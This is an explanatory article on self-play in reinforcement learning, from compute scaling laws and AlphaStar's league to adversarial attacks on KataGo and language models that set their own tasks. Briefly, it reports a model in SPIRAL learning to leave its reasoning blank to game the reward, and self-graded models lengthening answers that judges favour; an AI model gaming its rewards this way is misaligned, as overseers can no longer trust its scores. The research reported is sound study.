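$$\frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

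Applied to Jones's data for small Hex boards, the formula gives an exponent α of about 1.3. With that exponent, ten times as much compute gives odds of winning of about 20 to one, or a lead of 520 Elo points, and doubling the compute adds about 157 points. Connect Four and Pentago gave lower exponents. Neumann and Gros suggest that the difference may come from the games themselves, or from Jones having made his networks deeper as well as wider.

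Under a law like this, progress on a fixed number of chips appears to stall. With the Hex exponent, an agent gains 520 points between day 1 and day 10, about 58 a day, and another 520 between day 10 and day 100, fewer than six a day. This may explain part of AlphaGo Zero's slowdown after its first few days. To keep gaining at a constant rate, a developer has to keep multiplying the effective compute by adding chips or finding efficiency gains like Wu's.

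The law also assumes that the network grows with the compute. Neumann and Gros found that networks of a given size approached a performance limit as training went on, so extra practice eventually helped little unless the network was also larger.

Jones also found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with roughly a tenth of the search during play. A developer pays for training once but for search in every game, so one who expects a program to play billions of games should train it longer and let it search less.

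### Do the curves for language models flatten?

Reinforcement learning on language models usually has the model attempt problems with checkable answers. It doesn't have to involve self-play, but it raises the same question of how much skill more practice buys. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves:

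$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute, to a hundred times C_mid, raises this only to 99%.

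Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of a 100,000-GPU-hour training run, and the curves predicted the rest of the run well. Their own training recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the other recipes they compared. Scores can't go above 1, so any such curve has to flatten eventually, but this ceiling was well below 1.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with these results, notes, however, that longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow early progress. Model size matters most. A much larger model matched and then passed one with 8 billion parameters using only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A plateau in one model therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning has reached its limit, though moving to a larger model costs more.

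*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears only late, beyond the budgets of most training runs. Before that, a curve with a plateau and a simpler one, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant amount to the score, both fit the observed runs almost perfectly. Predictions for twice as much compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, so the evidence doesn't show where the plateau is for a developer using a hundred times as much. On either curve, though, equal gains in score eventually require multiplying the compute, and a score with a maximum has to level off.

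The philosopher Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic estimate in 2025 from charts published by AI companies. He calculated that using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves a model's scores about as much as using three times as much when it answers. For Jones's Hex agents, ten times the training helped about as much as ten times the search. If Ord is right, practice helps language models less than it helped those agents. But he relied on a small number of graphs, and different training methods could give different results.

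### When practice can't run faster than life

Shortly after AlphaGo Zero's release, the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* pointed out that many practical problems, unlike Go, have unclear rules or would take too much computation to simulate millions of times. A new crop variety, for example, has to grow before anyone can measure its yield.

Running parallel copies can only partly make up for slow feedback. AlphaGo Zero went through nearly 200 rounds of improvement in three days, each building on the last. If each round required growing a crop for three months, 200 rounds would take 50 years, however many fields the researchers planted at once. OpenAI Five learned from its long games before they finished, but this requires useful feedback along the way. AI research experiments fall somewhere in between Go and farming, as many are purely digital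 but still take days.

A learned simulator could speed up some of these tasks. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, though it still needed the real game for its practice matches. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a whole world from a written description, which a person or an agent can then explore for a few minutes. It produces 24 frames per second, so it runs in about real time. To gain experience faster, a developer would have to run many of these worlds in parallel. A large neural network generates every frame in each world, which takes much more computation than updating a simulated Go board.

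SIMA 2, a game-playing agent that DeepMind built on its language model Gemini, first learned from recordings of people playing. It then practised in unfamiliar games on tasks that Gemini set and scored. DeepMind reported that the agent could also improve this way in worlds made by Genie 3. These gains depended on Gemini scoring the attempts correctly.

DeepMind's Dreamer 4, also from 2025, is better evidence that practice in a learned simulator can teach a long task. It learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of human play, then trained an agent inside that model. The agent could mine diamonds in the real game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it rarely succeeded. Although it had never practised in the real game, its training depended on thousands of hours of recorded human play.

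## When does playing against copies stall or leave weaknesses?

An agent that trains only against its latest copy can keep beating its predecessor forever without getting any better. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock, and each new version learns whatever beats the one before. The second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again, which makes it identical to the first. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, so a developer who looked only at those games would think the agent was steadily improving.

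In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a method called fictitious play, in which each new version learns to beat the average of all past versions. In the table below, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. If two moves are equally good, the fictitious player picks the one it didn't just play. The last column shows the most an opponent could win per game, on average, against someone who picks at random from the fictitious player's past moves.

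| Round | Move that beats the latest copy | Move in fictitious play | Share of rock / paper / scissors so far | Most an opponent could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 100 / 0 / 0% | 1 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 50 / 50 / 0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 33 / 67 / 0% | 0.33 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 25 / 50 / 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 20 / 40 / 40% | 0.2 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 17 / 33 / 50% | 0.17 |
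| 30 | scissors | paper | 33 / 37 / 30% | 0.03 |
| 300 | scissors | paper | 33 / 34 / 33% | 0.003 |

Before round 4, for example, the past moves are one rock and two papers. Paper would win once and draw twice, while scissors would win twice and lose once. Both score +1, so the agent switches to scissors.

The fictitious player's latest move keeps cycling in runs of three, and only the average of its moves settles. To benefit from that average, a developer has to keep the old versions and choose among them at random, or train a network to imitate their average.

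### What game theory guarantees

A game is non-transitive if strategies can beat each other in a circle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Fictitious play copes with such circles in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, the average of each player's past strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

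In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also protects the player against unfamiliar opponents. If the game is symmetric, the player will at least break even on average, however the opponent plays. But the player may not win by much. For example, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

With more players, or with goals that partly overlap, both guarantees can fail. Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that fictitious play can cycle forever in some games that are not zero-sum. An equilibrium strategy may also fail against people who follow a different equilibrium. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has perfectly learned one is dangerous in a country that uses the other.

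Even in a two-player zero-sum game like Go, the guarantee covers only an idealised form of self-play, in which each new version is the best possible reply to the earlier ones. Real training finds an approximate reply, and mostly for the positions that come up in practice games.

### Training against a population

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions, which is a cheap step towards fictitious play. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a general method called policy-space response oracles:

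1. Start with one random policy for each player.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against that mixture, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 can vary. Putting all the weight on the newest policy brings back the endless circle, while equal weights give fictitious play. A third option is to take the weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with rock would then add paper. The equilibrium of those two is to always play paper, because paper beats rock, so the next addition is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium gives each a third of the weight. No new policy can beat that mixture, so training ends after two additions.

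The table takes much more computation to fill in as the number of players grows. If every player has ten policies, a two-player game has 100 combinations to test and a seven-player game has ten million.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources and build armies while seeing only part of the map. It has many strategies that beat each other in circles. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which trained in a league of three kinds of agent:

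- Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played against past members of the whole league, most often against those that beat them. An opponent that won 40% of its games against a main agent would come up four times as often as one that won 10%. Main agents also played each other, which kept the fast learning of ordinary self-play.
- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents. Their job was to find holes in the main agents' play, so it didn't matter if they would lose to everyone else.
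- League exploiters played against past members of the whole league and looked for weaknesses that all of them shared.

DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to a network trained on human games to encourage new strategies. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, so there were three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each agent trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, and DeepMind saved almost 900 different players during training.

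The final agents played anonymously on the game's official server, where they ranked above 99.8% of human players and reached Grandmaster, the top level, with all three races. In smaller experiments, agents trained by plain self-play had high Elo ratings but were more likely to start losing to versions they had once beaten. As league training went on, the main exploiters won less often, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to exploit.

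A league of agents can test strategies against each other, but its members have to find those strategies first. AlphaStar relied heavily on human games for this. Imitation alone put an agent above 84% of players. During reinforcement learning, the agents were also rewarded for following strategies from human games and penalized for drifting too far from the way people play. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. It will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct actions needed to use them well.

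AlphaStar's opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they couldn't study how it played. The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against a player who had studied it. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports exploiters that are much better at finding weaknesses, so AlphaStar's original exploiters had probably missed some.

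### How many different opponents?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, give a partial answer for a class they call Games of Skill, which they argue includes chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. They picture every possible strategy for a game arranged by strength, with the best at the top. The width at each height shows how much the strategies there beat each other in circles. The resulting shape looks like a spinning top, widest among middling strategies and narrow near perfect play.

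Strategies can be divided into layers, so that each strategy beats everything in the layers below. If the collection of opponents includes every strategy in one layer, and training finds a strategy that beats them all, that strategy must come from a higher layer, which is real progress. It can't come from a lower layer, because everything there loses to these opponents, or from the same layer, because it would have to beat itself. If the collection is missing part of the layer, the new strategy might just be another one in the same circle.

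The number of opponents needed therefore depends on the size of the layer, so it is largest in the middle, where an agent passes from poor to good play, and smaller near the top. This may be one reason human games helped AlphaStar, since they let it start with a varied collection of fairly strong strategies. But no collection can include every strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long games contain enormous circles of strategies, and they put the length of one in Go at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or more. A developer has to hope the collection covers the weaknesses that opponents will actually find.

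In 2022, researchers found an opponent that beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but loses to amateurs. Such opponents should be rare if Go narrows towards the top, as this account suggests.

### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero did, with two main changes. First, its opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. They started the adversary from random weights against early versions of KataGo, then moved it on to later versions and let KataGo search longer.

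The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. When the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the version with the new rule. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary's training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

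More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost most games. With 4,096 simulations per move, which should make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million simulations, which can take more than an hour per move, it lost 72% of 50 games.

People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. The team's game records in *Human games* show that he won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would normally let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo and four other Go programs.

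KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew of the weakness. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he wrote under the name lightvector that he had checked several other programs when it first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and they had it too. But Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to win games before their attack, even though professionals had been analysing games with KataGo for years.

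The adversary also shows how Elo ratings can mislead. Based only on its games against KataGo, its estimated rating would be more than 600 points above KataGo's, although amateurs can beat it. KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Under a strict definition of layers, all three belong in the same layer, which would have to stretch from amateur to superhuman play. A program's rating against its own copies is therefore good evidence of how it will do against opponents that play in a similar way, but little evidence of how badly it might lose to a different kind of opponent.

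### Did the defences work?

From December 2022, KataGo's training included practice games that started from ring positions, at first 0.08% of all games and later a few tenths of a percent. This was enough to stop the original adversary, but the adversary started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it for longer. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own.

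In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might make it hard for KataGo to evaluate large rings.

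| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's wins | Simulations per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | original adversary, trained further | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of arms race | last adversary in the race | 42% | 65,536 |
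| After nine rounds of arms race | fresh adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. The newly trained adversary in the arms race won 4% at 4,096 simulations. But each defence protected mainly against attacks that the program had already faced. To a human player, the ring attacks that still worked looked only slightly different from earlier ones and would have been little trouble to defend against.

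Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame. A copy of KataGo has the same blind spot as KataGo, so it rarely builds the trap, and KataGo never learns to avoid it. The transformer result supports this suspicion because it makes convolutional networks a less likely cause. However, the transformer also learned through self-play, and the researchers didn't train a strong Go program any other way, so the cause could instead be something about deep learning in general. A lack of examples is probably not the whole explanation, since the defended programs trained on many rings and still lost to new ones.

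KataGo's first official version with transformer networks came out in July 2026. These networks are stronger than its earlier ones, but the 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will remove the weakness.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, also beat KataGo 2–1 that month in an ordinary match with a two-stone handicap. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Three games are a small sample, and Shin said he could not be sure of winning regularly. He also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This could be another effect of training against copies, because a trap that might fool a person would rarely work on an equally strong copy.

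### Cooperating with strangers

Agents that learn to cooperate with copies can do badly with anyone else, because they develop private conventions. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. A pair that trains together will learn to choose the same one of the nine better levers every time. But two agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, and they match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. Two agents that haven't trained together should both choose the tenth lever, since it is the only one that stands out, and they would get 0.9.

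The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a strong type of self-play agent scored about 24 out of 25 with its training partner, but only about 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same training method. Such agents can learn a code in which a hint about red means "discard your oldest card", which is useless to a partner that has learned a different code. When the researchers randomly relabelled the colours for each partner during training, so that no code could depend on a particular colour, the average score with agents from other runs rose to about 15.

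Self-play agents have similar problems with people. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested agents in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to avoid getting in each other's way. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with human partners. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, generally did better with real people.

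In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and need allies to get ahead, although only one can win outright. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent on a version without conversation, using no human games. In a two-player variant, where the zero-sum guarantee applies, self-play reached a superhuman level. In the seven-player game, the self-play agent did poorly among agents that had started from human games, and those agents did poorly among copies of the self-play agent, because each had learned a way of playing that worked mainly with its own kind.

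In 2022 the group, by then part of Meta, kept self-play but added a penalty for moving too far from human behaviour. The agent chose its policy π to maximise

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau)$$

Here u is the expected score, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and D_KL measures how far π is from τ. λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. At λ = 0 the agent only tries to score well, and as λ grows it approaches pure imitation.

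Two agents of this kind played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Self-play had made them stronger than the people they learned from, and training on human games had kept their play close enough to human habits to work in games with people.

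## Can language models improve by setting tasks for copies of themselves?

Small language models have improved by setting tasks for copies of themselves, mostly in areas where a computer can check the answers. The gains are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, and these models had all learned from a huge amount of text before they started.

When AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself, every game produced new positions to learn from, the rules determined who won, and the opponent became stronger whenever the program did. A language model that trains itself has to get these things some other way, so it needs a source of tasks, a verifier, and something that makes the tasks harder as it improves.

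In the usual design, one language model writes a problem as the proposer and attempts it several times as the solver. Reinforcement learning rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of a useful difficulty. These rewards are only partly opposed, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not apply.

### First attempts: imitation and self-grading

Two methods from January 2024 replaced only some of what the board had supplied. In SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), Zixiang Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer prompts from a dataset that already contained reference answers. The next version learned to make the reference answers more likely and its predecessor's answers less likely. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8 in the first round and reached 63.2 in the fourth, which added only 0.2 points. Once the model's answers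 look just like the reference answers, it can learn nothing more from the comparison.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write several answers to each prompt and grade them out of five without reference answers. They then trained the next version to prefer the best-graded answer to the worst. The share of comparisons that the model won against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over three versions, after which the experiment ended. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, which may have helped, since another language model judged the comparisons and such judges tend to favour long answers. A follow-up later in 2024 attributed the speed at which gains from this kind of training levelled off to the grading, which earlier methods had done little to improve.

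### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced all three things at once. Their model sets itself tasks about short Python programs. Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. Given the input [1, 2, 4], it returns 20. The proposer can turn this into three kinds of task:

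- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output, 20.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that would produce it. Any list that gives 20 counts, so [4, 2, 7] is also correct.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

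The verifier is a code executor, which runs Python programs. For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The executor runs the program to get the output, so the proposer can set a problem without knowing the answer. The executor runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a program that uses random numbers would have no single correct answer. It also rejects programs that crash or use certain risky packages. Later, it runs code to check the solver's answers. This verifier is nearly as reliable as the rules of Go, but it can only check answers to questions about what programs do.

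Training began with a single example, a function that returns its input. From then on, the proposer received some of its earlier tasks in each prompt, with an instruction to produce something different. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had already been trained on large collections of text and code.

To make the tasks harder over time, Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer according to s, the share of attempts that the solver gets right:

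$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task, the proposer gets these rewards:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The reward is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds, but the proposer controls only how hard the task is, and luck decides the rest. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward is

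$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail and the proposer gets nothing. A task with a 1% chance of success per attempt earns only 0.07 on average, because the solver usually fails every time. A 10% chance earns 0.47, a 50% chance 0.50 and a 90% chance 0.10. The best value is about 26%, which earns 0.65. If the solver then improves until it gets the same task right 60% of the time, the average reward drops to 0.40. The proposer now does better by setting harder tasks, which challenge the improved solver as a stronger opponent does in Go.

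### Did it beat human-written problems?

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, whose tasks all differed in form from the training tasks. The table compares models with 7 billion parameters. Other groups trained Open-Reasoner-Zero and AceCoder-Rule by reinforcement learning on existing problem sets.

| Starting model and further training | Problems supplied | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
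|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, no further training | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Absolute Zero's best model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points more than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model, but the two started from different base models. When Absolute Zero started from the same base model as Open-Reasoner-Zero, it scored 1.8 points less. It also did no better overall than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of that base model, which scored 46.7. These results suggest that training on self-set tasks worked nearly as well as training on human-written problems, which is still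 impressive for a method that used none.

Larger coding models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. However, the 14-billion model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion model (20.2 against 23.9), so some of its gain may be ability it already had but hadn't shown. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written mathematics problems.

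In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, varied tasks mattered more than training the proposer to get the difficulty right. When they trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Predicting the output of a short program is a long way from a programmer's job. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, moved the same idea to real codebases, where the proposer plants bugs and the solver repairs them:

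1. The proposer explores a codebase, works out how to run its tests, and removes code or reverts past changes so that some tests fail.
2. It then weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug, as happens with real bugs that go unnoticed.
3. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passed the tests, that the bug makes some of them fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
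4. The solver receives the broken code and the missing tests, which show what the code should do. It earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise.

The proposer's reward works as in Absolute Zero, but on a different scale. If the solver repairs a bug in one of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.775. If the solver always or never repairs it, the reward is −0.8, and an invalid bug gets −1. Failed repairs also become new tasks, since they often resemble the mistakes that programmers make.

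Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta in this way. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy trained on human-written issue descriptions and tests in the same software environments. The benchmarks describe each issue in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the model had learned a more general skill than undoing its own bugs. OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of the harder problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore a useful second check.

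Each run used 512 of Nvidia's H100 processors, 448 of them just to generate attempts. Parallel copies speed up this work much as they did in Go, but an attempt at a software repair takes far more computation than a Go move.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, too, basing the proposer's reward on a bug's difficulty worked only slightly better than rewarding any valid bug. They suspect that a single number from a few attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn what makes a bug difficult. Fresh tasks did help, as a solver whose proposer kept learning did better than one trained on a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play. The proposer also needed human guidance. When told only to create bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, so the researchers told it to remove large pieces of code or bring back old versions.

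A second group had much less success with the method on a smaller scale. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, starting from 101 software issues. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, and about a third of that gain came from initial training on examples from a stronger model. The result suggests that the method needs more than a few rounds of practice on a small set of issues, but it isn't a failed replication, because the model, the tasks and the amount of training were all different.

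Liang and colleagues also measured how much practice was wasted on 63 planted bugs, with four repair attempts at each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and succeeded on three. The model learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so it could learn nothing from those 50 bugs, or 79% of the total.

To solve this, the researchers brought in a stronger model as a teacher. When the solver failed every time but the teacher succeeded at least twice, the solver was trained on the teacher's repairs before returning to self-play. This raised its SWE-Bench Pro score to 31.7%. Imitating the teacher on more than 6,500 tasks, without self-play, produced a score of 30.8%, a difference within the variation between test runs. The difference was clearer on a separate benchmark of command-line tasks, where the combined method raised the score from 11.0% to 17.2% and imitation alone lowered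 it to 9.8%. But a method that needs a stronger teacher cannot by itself improve the strongest model.

### Playing games in words

A language model can also play an ordinary game against itself, which brings back a real opponent and definite rules. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. They hoped that habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values would carry over to problems outside these games.

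The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and only the final result earned a reward. But the roles in a game aren't equal. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, so winning in that role is weaker evidence of good play. The researchers therefore kept a running average result for each role in each game and rewarded the model for beating that average. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left the reasoning before its moves blank.

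On eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from an average of 34.0 to 44.5, and an 8-billion-parameter one from 39.5 to 49.6. The training contained no problems from these subjects. It took 400 steps on eight H100 processors, far less computation than the bug-planting runs. When the smaller model instead imitated 25,000 games played by a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached only 39.7. Training on poker alone raised the smaller model's average to 43.4, so the other two games added about one point.

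These large gains came from base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained only 2.0 points, possibly because the games partly taught the base models to reason carefully before answering, which an instruction-tuned model has already learned to do.

### Conjectures and proofs

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, which makes Lean a verifier almost as good as the rules of Go. But suitable problems are scarce, because many of the available statements are too hard for a model to prove even once.

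STP, a self-play theorem prover that Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, uses two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy takes a known theorem and proposes a related statement, and the other tries to prove it. The conjecturing copy then trains on statements that the prover proved in only a few of its attempts. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems. The best earlier result was 13.2%, from a method that repeatedly trained a model on its own correct proofs of existing problems. STP also proved 65% of a set of competition problems when allowed 3,200 attempts at each.

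Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is much larger and closer to AlphaZero, since it combines a neural network with a tree search over possible proof steps. Its main training problems came from another model, which translated about a million human-written problems into Lean, with many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the proofs it found. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days.

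At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further during the competition. A language model wrote many variations on each problem, and AlphaProof trained on those until it could prove the original. This part of its training most resembles the proposer and solver design, although a different model proposed the problems. In 2025, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI surpassed AlphaProof's result, reaching gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language.

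### Questions for a search agent

Lean cannot check an answer about history or geography, but a proposer can start from a fact in a document and write a question whose answer is that fact. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer, called the examiner, runs a series of searches, links several facts and turns them into a question. The solver, called the student, gets only the question and the search tool, and its answer must match the one the examiner recorded.

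Earlier systems of this kind discarded the examiner's record of searches. π-Play gives it to a third copy of the model, the teacher, which uses it to estimate how likely each word of the student's work should be. This gives the student feedback on every step, as well as a right-or-wrong grade at the end. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher doesn't need to be a stronger model.

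The table shows average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks. The supervised agent, Search-R1, trained on existing questions and answers.

| Model | Untrained, with search | Supervised agent | π-Play, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.8 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.8 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 34.7 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

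π-Play finished ahead of the supervised agent at every size, by between 1.5 and 5.3 points. But most of the improvement came in the first round, and by the third round the smallest model had stopped improving. The questions had not stopped getting harder. A fixed version of the student answered 57% of the examiner's early questions correctly, but only 45% of the later ones. So a proposer can keep raising the difficulty without the solver getting much better at the questions that people ask.

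### How large and how general are the gains now?

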